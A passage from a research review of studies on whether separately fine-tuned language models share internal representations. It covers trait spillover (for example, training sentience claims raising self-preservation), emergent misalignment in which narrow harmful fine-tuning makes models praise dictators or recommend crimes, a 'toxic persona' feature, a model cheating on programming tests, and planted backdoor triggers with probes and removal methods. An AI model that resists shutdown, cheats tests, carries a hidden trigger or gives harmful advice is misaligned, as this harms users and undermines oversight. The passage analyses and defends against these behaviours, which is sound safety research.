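A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score below 0 means that the model is closer to another domain's group than to its own. The average score was 0.614 for activation differences and −0.043 for the adapters' weights. The comparison with weights is somewhat unfair, because Xu and colleagues concatenated the two LoRA matrices, A and B, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product BA and therefore the same effect.

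Each domain came from a single dataset, so the clusters could partly reflect the format of the answers. With five subsets of a more varied instruction dataset, the score was lower but still positive, at 0.41. Training on just 20 new examples from a domain was enough to place a Gemma model's vector nearest the right cluster for all five domains, and Llama and Qwen models' vectors for four of the five.

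Xu and colleagues also trained models on two domains at once and compared their vectors with those of the corresponding single-domain models. The table shows four of their ten pairs.

| Domains mixed | Similarity to first domain's vector | Similarity to second domain's vector | Similarity to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
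| Programming and medicine | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Common sense and medicine | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The sum was the best match for all ten pairs, though it beat the better single vector by just 0.015 to 0.11. For mathematics and programming, the mathematics vector alone did almost as well.

The mathematics and medicine row also suggests that the vectors for these two domains have something in common, although the subjects are unrelated. If the similarities are cosines and the two single-domain vectors were perpendicular, the squares of their similarities to a third vector could add up to at most 1, but here they add up to 1.06. A silhouette score won't reveal a shift that all 15 models share, because it measures only how the domains differ.

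In a further experiment, similar fine-tunes combined badly. For each of 26 test tasks, Xu and colleagues merged 20 fine-tunes from a public library of about 200, all of the same language model. Average accuracy was 34.3 per cent when the 20 were chosen at random, 36.3 per cent when the most similar fine-tune was always included, and 30.3 per cent when the 20 most similar were chosen. The researchers suspect that similar models interfere with each other, which would fit the idea that sums work best when the parts are separate.

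### How one trained trait changes others

These experiments cover different subjects. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied how strengthening one character trait changes the others. They call a change in an untargeted trait *spillover*. Their 24 traits fall roughly into four groups.

| Group | Traits |
|---|---|
| Self-regarding or hostile | narcissism, power-seeking, acquiring resources, self-preservation, spitefulness, punitiveness, neuroticism, sycophancy, risk affinity, claiming sentience, claiming superintelligence |
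| Considerate | agreeableness, cooperation, honesty and humility, caring about the user, caring about animals |
| Ethical outlook | utilitarian, deontological (rule-based), virtue ethics |
| Style and judgement | certainty, expected-value reasoning, following procedures, caring about aesthetics, complying with harmful requests |

They brought out each trait in four ways:

- a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the trait;
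- the prompt included eight questions with answers that showed the trait;
- supervised fine-tuning trained a rank-32 LoRA on 50 such answers;
- reinforcement learning rewarded the model when another language model judged that its answers showed the trait.

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the version of it from before chat training, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B, though not every method was used on every model. After strengthening trait A, the researchers asked at least 100 test questions about every trait B, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100. They stretched the ends of this scale, so that a move from 95 to 99 counts for more than one from 50 to 54, and divided by the standard deviation for that trait. If z_B is the resulting average, spillover is

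S(A → B) = z_B(after strengthening A) − z_B(before)

Fine-tuning a model on one trait also changed others, sometimes in large and unwelcome ways. Fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. Typically, the average change in the other traits was about a quarter of the change in the target trait.

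Hunter and colleagues then looked for ways to predict the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. They compared each prediction with the measured spillover by rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank the pairs of traits in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Prediction of fine-tuning spillover | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Spillover from the same fine-tuning in the other models | 0.71 |
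| Spillover from a system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from fine-tuning on all the other traits | 0.58 |
| Spillover from reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
| Effect of fine-tuning on nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Spillover in the reverse direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

The system-prompt result is weaker evidence than it looks that prompting for a trait and training it activate the same structure, because the predictor in the next row does equally well without any information about which trait the researchers trained. For a given trait B, that predictor is the average effect on B of training each of the other traits. Hunter and colleagues call this average *drift*.

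The correlations alone don't show whether the two predictions succeed for the same reason. Subtracting the average effect on each trait from both the prompted and the fine-tuned results, then correlating the remainders, would show how much of the 0.58 correlation depends on the trait.

Another reason for caution is that in-context examples predicted fine-tuning spillover well in the Qwen model without chat training (0.67) but badly in the chat version (0.16). The drift results suggest that any fine-tuning may wear away some of the chat training. Examples in a prompt would not reproduce that loss, which could explain the gap, since the model without chat training has none to lose.

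### Where the drift comes from

After fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-9B tended to claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and show less care for the user, whichever trait it had learned. Across the 24 traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the chat model and the version before chat training. The correlation fell to 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning seems to undo part of the character that chat training gave the model.

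Three copies of each model were fine-tuned as controls on neutral datasets, which were built in the same way but meant to show no particular trait. These runs shifted the chat model in the same direction but less far. Claims of sentience rose by 0.15, compared with an average of 0.72 across the trait runs, and care for the user fell by 0.34, compared with 0.99. Most of the drift on these traits therefore comes from something the trait datasets shared and the neutral ones lacked.

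One possible explanation is the choice of traits. Eleven of the 24 are self-regarding or hostile, so the average over all of them is not neutral. Another is the model that wrote the training answers. In a separate experiment with an earlier version of the dataset, Llama 3.1 8B moved towards the character of the model that had written its training data. The correlation was 0.90 when a small Qwen model wrote the answers and 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only 0.38, no better than chance, for a Nemotron model. Fine-tunes whose datasets were written by the same model can therefore share a trait that none of those datasets was meant to teach.

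The traits have structure beyond this drift. For 19 of them, the researchers subtracted each method's average spillover and found three groups of traits that varied together. In the first, narcissism went with claims of superintelligence, risk-taking and power-seeking. In the second, agreeableness and care for the user moved in the opposite direction to punitiveness. In the third, honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics went together. All three appeared in each model. However, they describe behaviour as scored by a single judge model, and each combination of trait, method and model had one training run.

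### A direction common to all the fine-tunes

In an appendix to the study, Hunter and colleagues looked for the same structure in activations. They used an earlier set of 24 traits and a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the numbers can't be combined directly with the spillover results. For each of 24 fine-tunes, they took the difference between its activations and the base model's at layer 31 and averaged it over 50 neutral prompts. This gave 24 directions, which form 276 pairs.

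All 276 cosine similarities were positive, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84. The main reason was an axis shared by all the directions, which accounted for about 52 per cent of each one's length. This axis might reflect the change from continuing raw text to answering questions, which all the datasets would teach. It can't reflect a drift back to the model's state before chat training, because this model was never chat-trained.

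A short calculation shows how much similarity such an axis produces. Take two directions of length 1. Let s be the length of the part of each that lies along the common axis, and let c be the cosine between the parts that remain when the axis is taken out. Then

cosine = s² + (1 − s²)c

With s = 0.52, s² is 0.27 and each remainder has a length of 0.85. If the remainders are unrelated, c is 0 and the cosine is 0.27. In three dimensions, the two directions could be (0.52, 0.85, 0) and (0.52, 0, 0.85). Compared with the cosines of random vectors, 0.27 would look like strong evidence that two traits are related.

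Some of this is automatic, because the axis is the average of the same 24 directions. Even 24 perpendicular directions would each have a cosine of 1/√24, or about 0.20, with their average. Correcting for this lowers the expected cosine only to about 0.24.

The formula can also be used to calculate the cosine between the remainders from the cosine between the full vectors. If both directions have 52 per cent of their length on the axis, a full cosine of 0.84 means that the remainders have a cosine of 0.78, so those two fine-tunes have much more in common than the axis. A full cosine of 0.09 gives −0.25, so the remainders point in somewhat opposite directions. With the same share on the axis, all the full cosines would be positive as long as no two remainders had a cosine below −0.37, which makes the absence of negative values much less striking.

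After removing the axis, Hunter and colleagues still found that traits with opposite behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the activations than pairs chosen at random (p = 0.68). Of the six behavioural groups in that earlier version of the study, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict. Activations averaged over neutral prompts may miss changes that appear only when a question concerns the trait, so the behavioural groups could have a basis elsewhere in the model. But on this evidence, the large cosines mostly come from changes that fine-tuning made to every copy.

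### What a similarity test has to subtract

Subtracting the base model's activations removes what the fine-tunes inherited, but not the changes that almost any training would have made. A fair test of two fine-tunes therefore also needs other fine-tunes of the same base model, trained on unrelated tasks with data of similar format, length and authorship. Their average difference from the base model estimates the common axis. The researcher removes that axis from both directions being compared, then checks whether their remaining cosine similarity is higher than it is between unrelated fine-tunes.

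The third group has to be separate from the pair being tested. Subtracting the average of two directions, a and b, from each one leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2, which have a cosine of −1 whatever the models learned. With 24 directions the distortion is much smaller, but it still pushes the average cosine slightly below zero.

What counts as common also depends on the third group. If all its members learned some hostile trait, their average would include hostility, and subtracting that average could hide a real link between two hostile fine-tunes. Models trained on neutral data avoid this problem, though the neutral runs above produced only part of the drift. It makes sense to report the cosine before and after each kind of subtraction.

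Without such controls, even a cosine close to 1 may be weak evidence of what a model learned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracked how fine-tuning moved models along a set of traits. In its Llama and Gemma models, nearly all the datasets clustered at a cosine of about 0.98, whether or not the training made the model misaligned. The size of the shift distinguished the dangerous runs more consistently than its direction did.

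A common axis may still affect behaviour even if it is removed from a comparison. All 24 traits might depend on it, for instance if it makes the model answer as a character with opinions of its own. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the axis while the fine-tuned models run and check which traits remain.

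## Models that become misaligned after training on different data

One family of fine-tuned models learned to give harmful answers in one narrow field and then began to behave badly in others. These models are the best-studied case of separately trained copies that seem to share a representation. Researchers have used ablation to test whether a common direction affects their behaviour.

### Emergent misalignment

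Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained hidden security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that, in that study, 20 per cent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 per cent of its answers to a wider set of 48.

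*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a harmless educational purpose. The educational dataset contained almost the same code as the original insecure one, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. The two datasets differed in whether the answers implied an author who was helping a student or one who was sabotaging a user.

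Most later studies measure misalignment in the same way. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above a threshold, usually 50. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight open models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misaligned answers could misbehave in very different ways.

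### A direction that transfers between fine-tunes

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built three datasets that produce the effect more reliably than insecure code does: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) then looked for a common representation in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe the method. For a layer ℓ, average the fine-tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers, do the same for its aligned answers, and subtract:

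v_ℓ = ā_ℓ(misaligned answers) − ā_ℓ(aligned answers)

Both averages come from the fine-tuned model, so subtracting one from the other cancels any constant shift that training adds to every activation. A general drift like the one in the 24 trait fine-tunes therefore can't by itself make two of these directions similar. They could still be similar because the base model already represents differences between harmful and harmless answers.

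According to Nadaf, the cosine similarities between directions from different fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B were above 0.8 in all but four layers. The ablations are more informative. In a fine-tune that gave misaligned answers 17 per cent of the time, removing the direction found at layer 24 from that layer alone lowered the rate to 4 per cent, and removing it from every layer lowered it to 0.25 per cent. Removing the same direction from two fine-tunes with different training data and different LoRA set-ups reduced misalignment by 90 and 78 per cent.

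These results meet the standard for interchangeable effects because a vector from one model suppresses the behaviour that another model learned from different data. The vectors for risky decisions and insecure code in the self-awareness experiments failed a similar test. However, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned all their models from the same chat model, so the direction could have existed before fine-tuning.

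The misalignment direction also differs from what the training added to the model. In a model fine-tuned with a rank-one adapter, the adapter's output direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. The two are nearly perpendicular, although Nadaf calculates that 0.04 is about 2.9 standard deviations above what random directions would give. The two vectors' effects became more alike in later layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. The later layers therefore seem to turn the adapter's output into movement along the common misalignment direction, so two adapters could add quite different vectors with the same result.

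A later paper by the same group offers a reason for the convergence. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient*, general misalignment is a more stable solution than misbehaviour confined to one field, and it reaches a lower loss on the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) changed the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tune to try to steer it towards a different solution. None of their strong runs stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

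### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied the question without assuming a single direction. They wrote new datasets of wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and added one of insecure code. Each advice dataset had an obviously wrong version and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on any of these datasets made it misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not.

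They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o, recorded on part of its pretraining data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning. They steered GPT-4o with each of these features, at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent. They singled out ten features that made the original model misaligned when added and the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

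The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) that ask the model to play such a character. Its activation rose in every misaligned model they examined, and the increase perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. They ranked features by average increase across nine misaligned models, which favours features those models share, but they report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most important ones.

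The rest of the picture depends on the training data.

| Feature | Text that activates it | Fine-tunes in which it was prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | speech by morally questionable characters | all the misaligned models |
| Sarcasm and satire | satirical reported speech | obviously wrong advice |
| Sarcasm in fiction | sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | obviously wrong advice |
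| Understatement | stories that play down serious events | subtly wrong advice |

The insecure-code model had the most unusual pattern of features and the most unusual behaviour. It mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy more often than the advice models, which were more likely to give users harmful advice. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal actions but not make more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did increase errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers, which is consistent with their active sarcasm features. These comparisons used one training run for each dataset, and Wang and colleagues describe their understanding of the link between features and behaviour as limited.

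The toxic persona feature can also be active without misaligned behaviour. When only 5 per cent of the training data was harmful, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, but the models gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misalignment appeared only when 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data was harmful. The feature's activation also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, but that model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

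Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, and the model takes on their other behaviour too. Their repair experiment fits this account. About 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment of the insecure-code model, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5 per cent. The repair may be less complete than these results suggest. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), reviewing other work, notes that harmless training can leave misalignment intact on prompts that resemble the original training data.

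### The same attention heads in three fine-tunes

A direction that several models share could come from different components in each. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, on the medical, financial and sports datasets. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of answers, one aligned and one misaligned. They then ran the base model on the same questions and replaced one head's output with the same head's output from the fine-tuned model. They scored each head by how much this increased the cosine similarity between the base model's activation at layer 23 and the misalignment direction.

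They scored all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the top five for each model. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were in the top five for all three models. Random selection would put fewer than one head on all three lists per thousand trials, on average. Heads just before layer 23 might have an advantage, but random selection from only the 96 heads in the six layers containing the top-scoring heads would still give an expected overlap of about 0.01 heads.

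Five heads account for only part of the change. On ten validation questions, moving all five into the base model at once produced about 22 per cent of the full shift towards the medical model's direction, 48 per cent for the financial model and 52 per cent for the sports model.

To test the effect on behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each fine-tuned model's five heads with the base model's outputs while the fine-tuned model wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

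| Share of misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Five selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The evidence is weaker for the medical model, where random replacements removed about 5 of the 16 points. The table also doesn't show the effect of the shared heads alone, because each set of five includes two that are not common to all three models.

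Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads by moving their outputs between fine-tuned models. This time they measured the model's preference between two fixed answers instead of letting it write its own:

S = average log-probability per token of the misaligned answer − the same average for the aligned answer

Let S_target be the fine-tuned model's normal preference, S_base its preference when the three heads are set to the base model's outputs, and S_donor its preference when they are set to another fine-tune's outputs. The share of the heads' original effect that the donor recovers is

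recovery = (S_donor − S_base) / (S_target − S_base)

For one question, the financial model's preference was 0.22. It fell to −0.04 with the base model's heads and to 0.08 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads recovered (0.08 + 0.04) / (0.22 + 0.04), or 46%, of the preference lost with the base model's heads.

On average over the test questions, heads from the medical model recovered 0.59 of the effect in the financial model and 0.83 in the sports model. The other four donor-target pairs recovered between 0.98 and 1.19. A value above 1 means the donor's heads had a stronger effect than the target's own. Recovery can also be high when the effect isn't harmful. On one question, giving the models the base model's heads made all three prefer the misaligned answer more, and the donors' heads reversed this increase.

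A control with harmless medical advice helps rule out a general effect of medical training. Replacing the outputs of the medical model's five heads in that control with the base model's outputs changed the control's preference only from −0.151 to −0.147.

The behavioural and transfer tests used only nine questions on one three-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each dataset. The medical fine-tune generated all the answer pairs, so all three directions came from the same text. They may largely reflect how any version of Qwen, including the base model, distinguishes those harmful answers from the harmless ones, which would give the search nearly the same target in all three models. The shared text wouldn't explain why the same heads changed, because the scores measure the difference between each fine-tuned head and its base version. But it leaves open whether training gave those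 heads a new function or strengthened one they already had, as fine-tuning did for the heads that track the contents of boxes.

### When the direction does not transfer

The medical, financial and sports datasets all contain questions from people seeking advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this shared format explains much of the convergence.

They first showed that the spread of misalignment is predictable. For each fine-tune, they averaged the base model's activations over the training questions and measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that average (1 minus the cosine similarity). The closer a question was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the base models. They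 sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the noise, and they chose the best layer for each model. Still, Zhang and colleagues independently found that activations from before fine-tuning predict how well aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

Li and colleagues then rewrote some of the data in another format but kept its content. The medical advice became functions that return a medical recommendation, for example, and the insecure code became conversations about how to write it. Misalignment was on average 52.5 per cent lower with the code format than with advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly found that misalignment spreads more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of task. Models trained to be bad tutors, for instance, misbehaved as tutors in many subjects, much more than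 models trained to give bad critiques did.

The misalignment directions also depend on format. The table shows the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions of pairs of fine-tunes, averaged over layers. The base models were 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3.1 and Qwen2.5. The aesthetic dataset consists of harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also causes emergent misalignment.

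| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

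Before ablation, the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28 per cent.

This result shows that removing a direction taken from one misaligned model doesn't always suppress misalignment in another, but it doesn't explain why misalignment increased. If the two directions were unrelated, removing one should have made little difference to the other model. The insecure-code direction might include something that limits the medical model's misalignment, or removing it might damage the model more generally. Removing a random direction would help distinguish these explanations. The medical model was also rarely misaligned to begin with. The insecure-code models in the OpenAI study were less misaligned than the advice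 models, so a direction taken from an insecure-code model may be harder to estimate.

Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives the model an evil persona. In separate tests, they prompted four base models to behave maliciously with a system prompt and with eight examples of malicious answers. The fine-tuned models' malice fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average was −0.08 with the system prompt and +0.43 with the examples, so the prompted models do not misbehave on the same questions as the fine-tuned ones. But the system prompt's results ranged from −0.66 in the Olmo model to +0.69 in a Gemma model, so the average describes none of them well. The experiment also compares only where the behaviour appears, so it does not rule out a persona that both methods activate. After fine-tuning, that persona could be stronger on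 some questions because the new weights respond to text that resembles the training data.

### The effect of answer length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how stable this misalignment is by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage produced misalignment, and as few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced its rate. The model then seemed to resist becoming misaligned a second time.

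The resistance came from a flaw in the data. The safe answers, which Rao and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o, were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the risky advice made the model misaligned again. They conclude that superficial features of a dataset can mislead researchers about how reversible the effect is.

They also looked for a sign in the weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. For each training step t, they subtracted the LoRA vector at step t from the vectors at steps t−5 and t+5, then computed the cosine similarity between the two differences. This is −1 if training is moving in a straight line and +1 if it has reversed direction. The similarity spiked at about step 200 in the first stage but not in the later ones, and the spike did not match the changes in behaviour.

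Nadaf replies that the difference in length was in the safe answers Rao and colleagues wrote themselves, so it does not affect the datasets on which the misalignment depends. Correcting it showed that the misalignment was easier to bring back, not that it had never been there. Nadaf also replies that an adapter's path during training is a different quantity from a direction in the finished model's activations, so a missing spike gives no evidence about whether several fine-tunes share such a direction. Both replies are fair. Rao and colleagues do establish that studies of repair need length-matched data, including studies that use repair as evidence for a shared mechanism.

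### A persona subspace in the base model

Soligo and colleagues took their direction from a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf looked for the same sort of structure in Qwen2.5-14B before it had any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference between the two sets of activations reflects the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four main directions of the differences in each field.

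Four directions span a *subspace*, and two subspaces can be compared much as two directions are. Put four perpendicular directions of length 1 from each subspace in the columns of U and V. The overlap is then

overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / 4

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random subspaces of this size it averages 4/5,120, or 0.0008. Nadaf's four fields had an average overlap of 0.51, roughly what would result if every direction in one subspace were at an angle of 45 degrees to the other. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more between fields, at 0.80, but the part of the persona subspaces common to all four fields mostly lay outside the corresponding part for style.

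Nadaf then added this subspace to the activations of the unmodified base model. As the strength increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 45.4 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Nadaf also removed the subspace from the activations at every step of a fine-tuning run that would otherwise have produced 27.7 per cent misaligned answers. This reduced the rate to zero, while removing a random subspace instead left it at 27.5 per cent.

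The second result needs caution because the model also stopped learning the narrow behaviour the data was meant to teach. The projection may have removed the ability to play a bad character of any kind, which Nadaf did not test. The control, a random subspace, also carries much less of the activations than the persona subspace does, so removing it takes away less information. Nadaf cites a similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) that partly addresses the first concern. They removed a persona direction while training another Qwen2.5 model with LoRA, and misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent while the model kept its narrow coding skill.

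Removing the subspace after fine-tuning had much less effect than removing it during training. Removal after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, whereas removing Soligo and colleagues' direction eliminated nearly all of it in a fine-tune of the same base model. Nadaf intervened at three layers and Soligo and colleagues at every layer, which could explain the difference. If it doesn't, the direction in the finished model must include something that the earlier subspace lacks.

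Nadaf also subtracted the shift that the medical, financial and sports models had in common. Their remaining shifts still had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for adapters with random weights. This comparison partly provides the control that the trait fine-tunes needed. But random adapters have learned nothing, so they can't show how similar three fine-tunes on harmless advice would be.

One author produced these results on one model. The subspace came from a version that had already had chat training, so it is unclear whether pretraining or chat training created it. It existed before the harmful data was introduced, as did the persona features in GPT-4o, which an autoencoder learned from pretraining text. The models therefore seem to have largely inherited their common structure, with each dataset adding a connection between its own subject and that structure.

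### Advice and code

There is good evidence that fine-tunes trained on conversational data share a common direction. Their directions have high cosine similarity in three Qwen2.5 and Olmo models from two research groups. Ablation transfers between fine-tunes in one of those models, and swapping heads has a similar effect in a smaller model. The direction also appears after training on the aesthetic dataset, so the training content need not be harmful. Training GPT-4o on correct advice in the same format did not make it misaligned, so the format alone is not enough to cause misalignment.

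The evidence on insecure code is mixed. In Olmo, the direction from insecure code is nearly perpendicular to the ones from advice. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active in both the code model and the advice models, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in both. These findings are compatible if the feature is only a small part of what distinguishes misaligned answers from aligned ones. For example, if the first coordinate stands for the persona, the second for what advice models add to it and the third for what code models add, the directions (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) both include the persona but have a cosine similarity of only 1/10. Removing an entire direction could then have side effects that removing the persona alone would not.

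This doesn't fully settle the matter, because with such an overlap ablation should help a little, but in Olmo it made things worse. Nadaf's subspaces don't settle it either, because the subspace for code, one of the four fields, came from system prompts, and the comparison of finished fine-tunes covered only advice. Nadaf's own models trained on insecure code also gave misaligned answers in only 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, no more than those trained on the educational version.

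Insecure code also causes misalignment less reliably. Nadaf cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found misalignment consistent between training runs in only 2 of 12 open models, with the effect concentrated in the largest. Most of the evidence for a common direction comes from Qwen models and from datasets designed to produce strong misalignment.

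## Trained triggers and whether they share a mechanism

Emergent misalignment spreads to questions that have little to do with the training data. A backdoor is much narrower because the behaviour appears only when its trigger is present, which makes it the clearest case of a prompt activating a trained behaviour. Researchers who study backdoors usually know the trigger, so they can compare a model's activations on the same text with and without it.

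### Probes for sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models, which they called *sleeper agents*, to misbehave when a trigger was present, for instance by writing exploitable code. They found that the behaviour could survive standard safety training. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) proposed a way to detect such behaviour without knowing the trigger.

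Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt this probe to compare it with their own method. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 50 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and sorted them by whether the answer suited a well-behaved or a misbehaving model. The probe is the difference between the average activations for the two kinds:

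v = ā(well-behaved) − ā(misbehaving)

The probe scores a new prompt by taking the dot product of v with the prompt's activation. Accuracy is the chance that the probe ranks a random triggered prompt and a random clean one in the right order, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The probe's average score was only 0.40 to 0.67 across six models and several backdoors. It did best where the trigger led to harmful answers. In three Qwen3 models, it scored 0.70 to 0.84 on two such backdoors, but only about 0.5 on one that withheld answers until the user gave a password. The probe may therefore detect harmful answers more than the trigger itself. The rebuilt version used different models, questions and backdoors, so its weak results don't overturn the original finding.

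### How a phrase switches the language

Gaperon is a family of English–French models whose developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One fixed three-word phrase makes the models continue English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The triggers work up to 99 per cent of the time.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, summarise two earlier studies of what happens inside these models. Lasnier and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on three sizes of Gaperon. They found that the heads the trigger activates largely overlap with the heads that ordinarily encode the output language, so the backdoor reuses existing circuits much as fine-tuning often does. Kulumba and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model in three stages:

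1. Attention heads in early layers combine the words of the trigger at its last token.
2. The combined signal passes through the middle layers in a part of activation space that ordinary language probes miss.
3. The MLP in the last layer converts the signal into higher scores for French words.

The whole signal passes through the trigger's last token. Disrupting all the activations there stops the backdoor but also damages the model's normal abilities, so Antoun and colleagues looked for smaller parts to remove. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the MLPs and the residual stream, and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or samples of the pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "French" would look like a feature for the trigger.

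They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts it detects with the share of its activations that are correct, so a score of 1 means no mistakes. In layer 15 of the eight-billion-parameter model, all three places contained features with an F1 of about 1, but only those in the residual stream gave much control over behaviour. Amplifying one residual feature made the model continue in French on 89 per cent of prompts without the trigger. Removing the selected residual features cut the French trigger's success from 82 to 3 per cent and the German trigger's from 92 per cent to zero. Amplifying one attention feature with a perfect F1 produced French only 1 per cent of the time, and removing the selected attention features had no effect.

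These are the best results from many autoencoders, so they show the best case for a site. They also confirm that a feature can detect a trigger perfectly without helping to cause the behaviour.

Removing the behaviour was easier than producing it. In the layer-by-layer tests, no residual feature for the German trigger made the model write German more than 1 per cent of the time. A German feature from an autoencoder trained on text without triggers made it write German 93 per cent of the time. But replacing the activations with that autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the real trigger's success to zero. The autoencoder had learned a feature for German but lost the trigger's signal, which suggests that the two are separate at this layer.

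The French and German triggers share some detectors in the eight-billion-parameter model, where 13 of 27 layers had at least one feature with an F1 of 0.8 or more for both triggers. None of the ten comparable layers in the one-billion-parameter model had such a feature. Each model learned both backdoors during pretraining, and both backdoors switch the language, so this overlap can't show whether backdoors with less in common would share detectors.

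### Removing one backdoor out of eight

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained triggers share a mechanism by training eight backdoors into one model and removing one at a time. The backdoors fell into four classes, and each had its own trigger of three unusual words.

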